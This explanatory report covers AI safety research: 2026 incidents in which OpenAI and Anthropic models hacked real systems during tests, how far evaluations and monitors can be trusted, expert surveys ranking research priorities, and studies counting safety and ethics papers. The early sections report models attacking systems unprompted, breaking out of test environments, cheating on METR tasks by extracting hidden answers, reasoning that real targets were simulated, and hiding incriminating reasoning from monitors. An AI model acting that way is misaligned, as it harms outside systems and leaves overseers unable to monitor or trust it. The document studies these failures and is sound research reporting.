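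To test whether models would attack systems without being asked, OpenAI used simulated copies of tasks from a July test that had gone badly wrong. Each task gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. How reassuring Astra's result is depends on the number of trials. If a model makes no attempt in 100 independent trials, its true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean roughly 300 attempts in 10,000 runs. Developers run hacking evaluations many thousands of times, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

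OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Because of the threshold, it had delayed parts of Astra's development by several weeks, moved engineers to work on safeguards and restricted what most customers could do. But OpenAI both set the threshold and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

### What the incidents changed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part in the break-in, but Astra did not (Fortune, 2026).

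OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, gives both the breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the slowdown, so the effect of the breach alone is unclear. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

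When work resumed, OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into its new, more secure environments first, which also shows a change in priorities. Before the breach, OpenAI had concentrated monitoring on the runs that looked riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at Sol's level or above. If the system raises a top-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this continuous monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It could have used that power for research or for customers, which is an example of Gan's trade-off.

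OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a mistake in the setup had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own testing.

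| What Anthropic paused after the incidents | Position on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners | Resumed, with new rules for the partners |
| The same kind of tests inside the company | Resumed after a brief pause |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Mostly resumed, but some tasks still awaited manual review or better monitoring |

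Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The transfer began in April, months before Anthropic discovered the incidents, because the security team had concluded that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the transfer alongside the pauses, which could make it look like a response to the incidents. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

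The forecast was right that security mattered but missed where the accidents happened. Anthropic acknowledges that the April effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, which supports Dobbe's complaint about neglected settings. The partner had left the internet connection open, the prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, and in one test the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In many cases Anthropic reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A control diagram of the whole arrangement would at least have led someone to ask who was checking that the test environment was sealed.

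Anthropic also tested one suspected cause of the models' behaviour. In April it had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of the tasks for problems such as being broken or offering rewards a model could earn by cheating. Later it deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed such cheating. In simulations based on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several released models behaved as badly. This is better evidence for fixing training tasks than the incidents alone, because Anthropic changed one thing and compared the results. However, another language model simulated the outside systems throughout, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training was the only cause.

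### How far to trust the tests

Thresholds depend on measurements, and some of these have become hard to interpret. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The tasks are more than 100 pieces of coding work that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, Sol extracted the expected answer from hidden code. The estimate then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

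| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. It still judged that Sol was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. METR based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgment may well be sound, but the measurement itself contributed little to it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to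 treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Faulty test items can also distort scores. If a model has already seen the answers, its score overstates its ability, so OpenAI replaced ExploitBench with tests using newer flaws. An impossible task makes the score understate the model's ability. It can also be dangerous, because an agent that finds no legitimate solution will often look for an illegitimate one. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every hacking challenge has a solution before they run it.

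A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed Sol reasoning about its test environment. By contrast, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the July report, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

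In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clues that the target was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search of about 141,000 records had missed. A second search, of 481 million records, found no others of similar severity. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

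Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since built simulated versions of the incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. The 30% figure may therefore overstate how often they would do this to a real target. But Mythos 5 also wrote that a situation was simulated when it was real, so a developer can't simply discount the figure.

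Good results can be just as ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because it meant OpenAI's monitoring could catch problems. But it said a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour in later models could make it more concerned, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Just over two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. It also reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though mostly in tests that told it to try. Fewer flags may therefore reflect better behaviour, better concealment or both, and monitoring written reasoning alone can't show which.

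### How far the thresholds bind

A developer can drop a safety commitment when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows. The original version, of September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Three further versions had taken effect by 26 May.

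A voluntary threshold thus binds a developer only as long as the developer keeps it. Anthropic dropped the pledge but still paused some of its training that summer, without the old rule requiring it to. Those pauses were much smaller than the one it had originally pledged. They lasted weeks, covered the riskier training and tests, and ended as the company put new safeguards in place. OpenAI's handling of Astra was similar, and within a month its engineers had produced safeguards that the company considered sufficient. Neither case shows what a developer would do if the safeguards took a year and a competitor was ready to release.

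## What experts rank first when they are asked

Researchers and funders have to decide which tests, safeguards and theories deserve work, and they often ask specialists. Some organisers collect scores, some draw up ranked lists, and others look for priorities that all the specialists can accept.

### Scores for 105 research areas

In May 2025 Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and seven co-authors published *Expert Survey*. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly the authors of papers they had chosen as examples of each area. Only 53 rated at least one area. Each respondent picked the broad categories they knew well, then said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

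- **Importance:** solving the area's core challenges and applying the solutions would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra investment of about $10 million over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The authors averaged the answers for each area and multiplied the two averages, which gives a score of at most 25. These areas came top:

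| Research area | Importance (number of raters) | Tractability (number of raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
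| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Nine of the top fifteen areas concern evaluation, detection or monitoring, while traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom. Respondents may well think theory is less useful, but the tractability statement also counts against it, because slow research seldom produces measurable results within two years. The paper acknowledges that its definitions put such work at a disadvantage.

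The score is calculated from degrees of agreement rather than amounts of good, although it resembles the expected-value formula that philanthropic funders use. Someone who thinks one area would prevent 200 deaths and another 2 million could strongly agree that both are important and give both a 5. The score therefore can't show how much more good a donor would do by choosing the top-ranked area instead of the tenth.

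### Important work that $10 million may not buy

O'Brien and colleagues also looked for areas that scored at least 4 for importance but much lower for tractability. Their summary counts eight, all in applied security or in understanding how models work. The table in the body of the report has nine, because it includes a training method that fits neither description:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
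|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's systems | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain of software and parts | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification, in which weaker AI systems help train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 |
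| Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 |

For seven of the nine areas, the average response was neutral or leaned slightly towards agreeing that $10 million would help. Only two areas averaged below 3, the neutral point on the scale, so "not tractable" is a strong description of these results.

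The cost also depends on who funds the work. A large AI company can move its own engineers to security work, as Anthropic did in 2026, but a foundation with $10 million can't. The paper recommends larger, coordinated programmes for this work and suggests that governments pay for some of it.

### How far one answer can move an area

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had answered 4, the average would have been 14 ÷ 3 = 4.67 and the score 4.67 × 4.25 = 19.83, putting the area third. If that person had answered 3, it would have scored 18.42 and come sixth. One of the second area's three importance ratings was a 4. If it had been a 5, that area would have scored 21.67 and come first.

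A single answer changes the top score by 1.42 points, and 4.25 points separate first place from fifteenth. Scores based on more raters change less. Sixteen people rated work on detecting hidden abilities, which came sixth with 18.59, and one lower answer on importance would have lowered its score by only 0.27 points.

The list has other weak points. The authors say they kept only areas that averaged at least 4 on both statements, but two of the fifteen averaged below 4 on tractability, at 3.86 and 3.50. The area with 3.50 is the study of how language models reason, which therefore appears among both the most promising and the least tractable areas. Another 29 areas got too few ratings to be scored, so their absence from the ranking doesn't mean that experts rated them low.

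The choice of respondents may have raised the scores generally. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a strong signal for funders. But the survey invited people who publish in these areas and asked them to rate what they knew best. Researchers who think their own subject is unimportant, or that money wouldn't help it, have often moved to another one. Because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether people favoured their own work. They reasonably advise readers to treat the results as "directional". The survey supports the broad preference for evaluation and monitoring much better than it supports any particular order within the top five.

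### What security leaders would do first

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked a narrower question, which was how to protect AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse and how to defend everyone else against attacks that use AI. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society and refined the answers at a workshop. Instead of multiplying importance by cost-effectiveness, they published a separate top ten for each. The first six places were:

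| Place | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI | A public hub for security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports | Specifications for the most demanding red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses |
| 3 | Rules on what AI agents have permission to do | Plans for responding to security incidents |
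| 4 | Confidential computing, which protects models and data while they are in use | A framework for managing the risks of AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models for an AI system that attacks the infrastructure it runs on |
| 6 | Partnerships between government and AI companies | Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports |

Only two of the six most cost-effective areas are also among the ten most important: information sharing and the framework for agents, which came tenth for importance. The top entry on each list shows why they differ so much. A deterrence strategy, first for importance, could have an enormous effect, but only if a government adopts it and rivals believe it. A few people could build a library of security guidance, first for cost-effectiveness, in months, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

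Multiplying each pair of judgments into a single score would have hidden this difference. With separate lists, a small donor can start from the right-hand column and a government from the left. Anthropic's search of its own records after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that information sharing is a sensible choice for either.

Some of the authors would profit if readers followed their advice. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluations and security audits, and two of them co-founded it and hold equity. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents, which are one of the paper's four themes.

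Gekker and colleagues disclose all this in detail. RAND, the research organisation where several of the authors work, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them whether the method could favour the authors' businesses. This is much better practice than *A Path*, which did not disclose some of its authors' company ties. Disclosure does not remove the problem, since people who sell audits may sincerely overestimate what audits achieve. Recommendations that compete with the authors' products, or are unrelated to them, are easier to trust.

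The two exercises produced similar results for confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for model weights. Gekker's leaders ranked them fourth and eighth for importance, but placed neither among their six most cost-effective areas. O'Brien's respondents also rated both kinds of work as important but doubted that a modest sum would achieve much. The results are not entirely independent, because Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, gave feedback on the survey and co-wrote the security agenda.

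### Agreement without a ranking

The government of Singapore has sponsored a different method, a meeting to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Over 100 people from universities, companies and governments met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The result, the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, is meant to identify areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable". The Singapore AI Safety Institute calls it a "living document" and invites further comments.

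A second meeting followed in May 2026 and produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The new edition takes account of more capable and more widely used AI agents and a growing number of incidents and cases of misuse. Besides research, it covers emerging practices for managing the risks of agents. The organisers say they want private and public funders to invest enough for safety research to keep pace with AI's abilities.

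The political advantage of this method is that competing companies and governments can more easily act on a research agenda they have discussed together. The 2026 edition argues that only coalitions of companies or countries can deal with many of the risks to society. But because the method relies on agreement, it favours topics that nobody objects to. An idea that ten specialists consider vital and the other ninety consider a waste of time will do badly, even if the ten are right. The 2025 edition also did not explicitly rank its research directions, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, so a funder with money for only one of two listed topics needs some other way to choose.

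### What AI researchers think of safety research

All these exercises drew mainly on people who already work on AI safety, security or policy. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys a much wider group, researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, about 15% of those contacted.

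In that survey, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it had. The question defined this research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its abilities, with examples ranging from existential risk to public policy. Some respondents saw a version that also listed work on biased models, but their answers did not differ significantly, so support does not seem to depend on whether people have remote or present harms in mind. The question did not ask what should get less priority, so respondents could agree without making a trade-off.

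Respondents read a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those who answered, 54% said the problem was very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

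Those answers are consistent if respondents considered tractability as well as importance. A researcher may think a problem matters greatly but is too hard to make progress on yet, or that it will be easier to study once more advanced systems exist. The survey had no question about reasons, so both explanations are guesses. A high importance rating alone does not show that a respondent would fund that problem first.

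The next survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts had collected the answers in December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The main results changed little:

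| Question | 2023 survey | 2024 survey, published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research should have more priority | 70% | 72% |
| Slower AI progress would make them most optimistic | 35% | 34% |
| Faster AI progress would make them most optimistic | 38% | 34% |
| Spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 83% |
| Median probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
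| Mean probability of the same | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to give round figures such as 5% or 10%, so the median jumps when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. In the 2024 survey that share was 51% across three wordings of the question, so the median might not have changed if a slightly different group had responded.

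Wording also affects these probabilities. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to different versions of a question about extinction or similar disempowerment. One group of 1,321 gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause this in any way. Another group of 661 gave a median of 10% that it would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. Because the groups were large and randomly assigned, mentioning loss of control probably raised the estimates.

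According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the 2023 survey results were all variations on a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The surveyed researchers agreed more strongly on safety research, and that agreement is a better guide to what to do next.

The form of a question can also change how concerns rank. In the 2024 survey, 46% of respondents thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, after reading a description of that scenario. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a separate survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question. Only 3% named existential risk, although a larger share mentioned control or alignment of future systems. Malicious use was named by 11%, misinformation by 9% and jobs by 7%. People can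 take a danger seriously when it is described to them without naming it unprompted. Neither result shows which research area they would expand first.

### How much harm counts, and who answers

Panels that seem to rank the same thing often have very different harms in mind. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of a major harm from AI by the end of 2050 at 62%. Each study defines severe harm by a threshold of either deaths or financial loss, so dividing the financial threshold by the number of deaths gives the loss that counts the same as one death.

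| Study | Deaths | Financial loss | Loss that counts the same as one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Expert Survey* | More than 100 | More than $10 billion | $100 million |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The organisers surely did not intend these figures as prices for a life, but the second row shows how easily a reader could misunderstand the result. A series of cyberattacks that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, and so would an epidemic that killed a million people. An expert who thinks such cyberattacks are likely and such an epidemic is almost impossible could still put the risk of a catastrophe above 10%.

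The 272 experts did not agree on what came first, even though they rated the risks over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when each expert named three top concerns, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5% chose the centralisation of power. An even spread over the 24 risks would have given each 12.5%, so the leading concern got only about twice that. With cost-effective measures in place, the estimates fell for every risk, but five stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment. These estimates give some indication of tractability, but they do not show which measure a funder should pay for.

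About 10% of the people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied. If 72% of them want more priority for safety research, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7%, if all the others disagree, to 97%, if they all agree. But the majority would disappear only if support among those who did not reply were below 48%, which is 24 points lower than among those who did. Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, and his co-authors found that most groups had responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That makes such a large gap less likely, although people with strong views on AI risk might still have been more likely than others in their group to answer.

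A survey's invitation list can also leave out important experts. AI Impacts believes that its 2024 survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences it used to choose whom to invite. Those researchers see unreleased models and know which safeguards have failed, but their employers' plans may influence what they consider feasible.

Research priorities deserve the most confidence when groups with different members and methods agree on them. Work on AI agents is the best example. Monitoring agents ranked fourth in O'Brien's survey, a framework for managing their risks made both of Gekker's lists, and agents received new attention at the 2026 meeting in Singapore. Such agreement is a good reason to look at a field first, but it isn't evidence that the work reduces harm, since experts read the same papers and may share the same mistakes.

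Some of the experts' judgments will be testable. Those who rated an area highly tractable in O'Brien's survey were predicting that $10 million would bring measurable progress within two years. If an area received about that much after the survey closed in March 2025, researchers could start checking in 2027 whether it had made that progress.

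## What the research communities publish and how they work

Specialists who answered O'Brien's survey ranked evaluation and monitoring among their top priorities. Publication records show what researchers actually write about, who they write with and what evidence each community accepts. These records omit work that never becomes a paper and seldom show why someone chose a subject, so a few researchers have studied the safety community itself.

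### Counting safety papers

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, a study written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, set out to learn whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. The two collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three cover language processing and three cover ethics and society. A language model then put each paper in one of four classes, according to its main focus:

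- **Safety:** aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.
- **Ethics:** harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions for which nobody answers.
- **Reliability:** robustness, uncertainty and explanation in narrow or already deployed models.
- **General machine learning:** everything else.

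A second, more detailed pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7% throughout, and safety papers outnumbered them in 2025. The share of safety papers rose fastest just after the open letters of 2023, but companies were also releasing chat models to the public in those years, which gave researchers much more to test. The effects of the letters and the releases can't be separated using these counts.

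Three subjects account for 72% of the safety papers. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, has 761 papers, red-teaming has 422, and alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people want, has 398. Silva and Oduro found only 18 papers mainly about monitoring, 14 about scheming and deception, and 11 about evaluating dangerous capabilities. O'Brien's respondents had put these kinds of work among their top five areas.

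The gap partly reflects where people publish. The count leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports and the special conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are natural places to publish an evaluation. It would not include OpenAI's tests of Astra or Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents. The figures therefore show what the main conference tracks accept, but they are a poor measure of how much evaluation is done.

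The mix of subjects also changed as the field grew. The percentages below come from the study, and multiplying them by each year's total gives the approximate number of papers.

| Group of subjects | 2020 (34 papers) | 2025 (1,282 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% (19 papers) | 32.5% (about 417) |
| Attacks, defences, capability control and threat modelling | 18% (6) | 60% (about 770) |
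| Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act | 17.6% (6) | 0.6% (about 8) |

Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations "almost disappeared", which is true only of its share of papers. The number of papers on it hardly changed, and the share fell because almost all the growth was in other subjects. They also warn that shares based on fewer than 50 papers are unstable. For example, if three of the six theory papers from 2020 had gone to a different conference, the starting share would have been below 10%.

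### How far to trust a language model's sorting

To check the sorting, the researchers gave samples of the papers to a second language model from a different company and compared the answers. Two models can agree by luck, especially when one answer is much more common than the other, so they also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

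The models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, with a kappa of 0.89. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always agreed. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was one of the paper's main goals, but kappa was only 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

One of the two researchers then read every case in the samples where the models disagreed on a label that mattered. She agreed with the study's own label in 96 of 131 cases. In the first pass she found 18 errors, all of them papers that the study's model had kept but should have dropped. This check can't find papers that both models got wrong, and no one else repeated her reading.

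These weaknesses affect some results more than others. If a third of the 2025 safety papers were misclassified, safety's share would still be more than eight times what it was in 2020. But safety led ethics that year by only 69 papers, so a small error in either count could reverse the order. The lead is much more secure among papers from the machine-learning and language conferences alone, where safety had 1,255 and ethics had 836.

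### Evidence from models and evidence from people

The two fields rely on very different evidence. A paper could count under several headings in this table:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
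| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

This supports Dobbe's complaint that developers test the model and neglect the setting it runs in. Automated metrics are easy to run, and other researchers can repeat them, but they would not have revealed the open internet connection behind Anthropic's incidents. Ethics papers use evidence from deployed systems more often, but still only about one in twenty does.

Silva and Oduro report that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, against 78% of ethics abstracts, but their coding rules widen this gap. They do not count abstracts that mention only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general, so a paper about stopping a catastrophic engineered epidemic might not be counted. They also define the ethics class as research on harm to people and groups. A more telling result is that 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind, so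 a reader would have to look elsewhere to learn what the research is meant to prevent.

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. This count depends partly on how the researchers sorted the papers, though they treat it as independent, because their rules put most work on social bias in language models in the ethics class. The 254 papers from both classes that focus on race provide better evidence. The model recorded separately whether each abstract described the racial harm in safety or ethics terms, and only three used safety terms.

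Several of those papers found that safeguards such as filters for toxic language and hate speech, and even alignment training, can harm speakers of African American English. A filter that wrongly blocks one group's ordinary speech is faulty, so a safety engineer has reason to measure the fault under any definition of the field. Yet the papers presented the fault as an ethics problem.

Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They did not measure severity, so their data can't settle this. Their argument about the companies' safety policies is better supported. Most of these policies, except NVIDIA's and Cohere's, have no threshold for discrimination, so work on it is likely to wait.

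### The same papers under another definition

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) had already read the safety literature and come away with almost the opposite impression. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, they worried that treating AI safety as another name for work on existential risk would exclude engineers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction forecasts against safety measures in general.

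Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that mention AI or machine learning together with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following links from 11 influential ones. They read these, kept 383 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, where systems fail because their data are corrupted, mislabelled or unusual. The smallest deals with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction, and it includes the few papers that discuss existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh infer that AI safety is a continuation of the safety engineering long practised in aviation and nuclear power.

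Their choice of search words accounts for much of this result. "Robust" is a common statistical term for a method that copes with bad data, so searching for it brings in a lot of ordinary reliability research. Silva and Oduro put that kind of research in a separate class so that general improvements in reliability would not count as safety. They chose this narrow definition because it matches the risks that trigger action under the companies' policies. The review also stopped at 1 November 2023, while 85% of the safety papers in the later count appeared in 2024 or 2025.

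The effect of a definition is easiest to see when two teams sort the same papers. Roytburg and Miller, whose account of the safety and ethics traditions came up earlier, used a broad definition of safety that includes robustness and explanation. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers that appeared in both datasets and compared the labels. The table gives the two main groups:

| Label from Roytburg and Miller | Papers | Ethics in the later study | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
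|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |

The two teams largely agree on which papers count as ethics, but one team excludes nearly three-quarters of the papers that the other counts as safety. The field's share of publications therefore means very little without the definition used to calculate it.

A third definition, discussed by Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) in *What Is AI Safety?*, is that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI systems. They find the idea appealing but say it is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk. This definition would count most ethics papers as safety papers, so the two fields could no longer be compared as rivals. Together they made up about 12% of the accepted papers in 2025.

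Both the narrow count and the broad review found few peer-reviewed papers directly about catastrophe, despite their different definitions. In the review, catastrophe belongs to the smallest of the eight risk types. In the later count, only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy models. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take the scarcity as a sign that safety is mostly practical engineering, while Silva and Oduro think it suggests that the field's research does not match its public case.

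A less dramatic explanation is that researchers who fear a catastrophe often study something smaller. Amodei and colleagues deliberately did this by writing about a cleaning robot that breaks a vase. A paper on how a small model stores facts may come from someone who worries about superintelligence or someone who has never thought about it. Titles and abstracts usually don't show which, so although these counts are good evidence of what people study, they reveal little about their motives.

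### Who writes with whom

To find out whether safety and ethics researchers work together, Roytburg and Miller built a network that links two authors if they have written a paper together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those containing any of 216 keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. They then excluded authors with only one paper, leaving 4,564 people in the network.

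Their main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it is the share of links that join two people in the same camp:

homophily = links within a camp ÷ all links

Overall, 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within a camp. The share was 73.5% for links involving safety authors and 68.2% for links involving ethics authors. The overall figure is higher than both because a link between the camps counts once in the total but lowers the figure for each camp. For every 100 links between the camps, there were about 277 between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors, so 491 of every 591 links stayed within a camp. If the same people had found their co-authors at random, about 51% of links would have done so, which shows a fairly strong preference for one's own camp.

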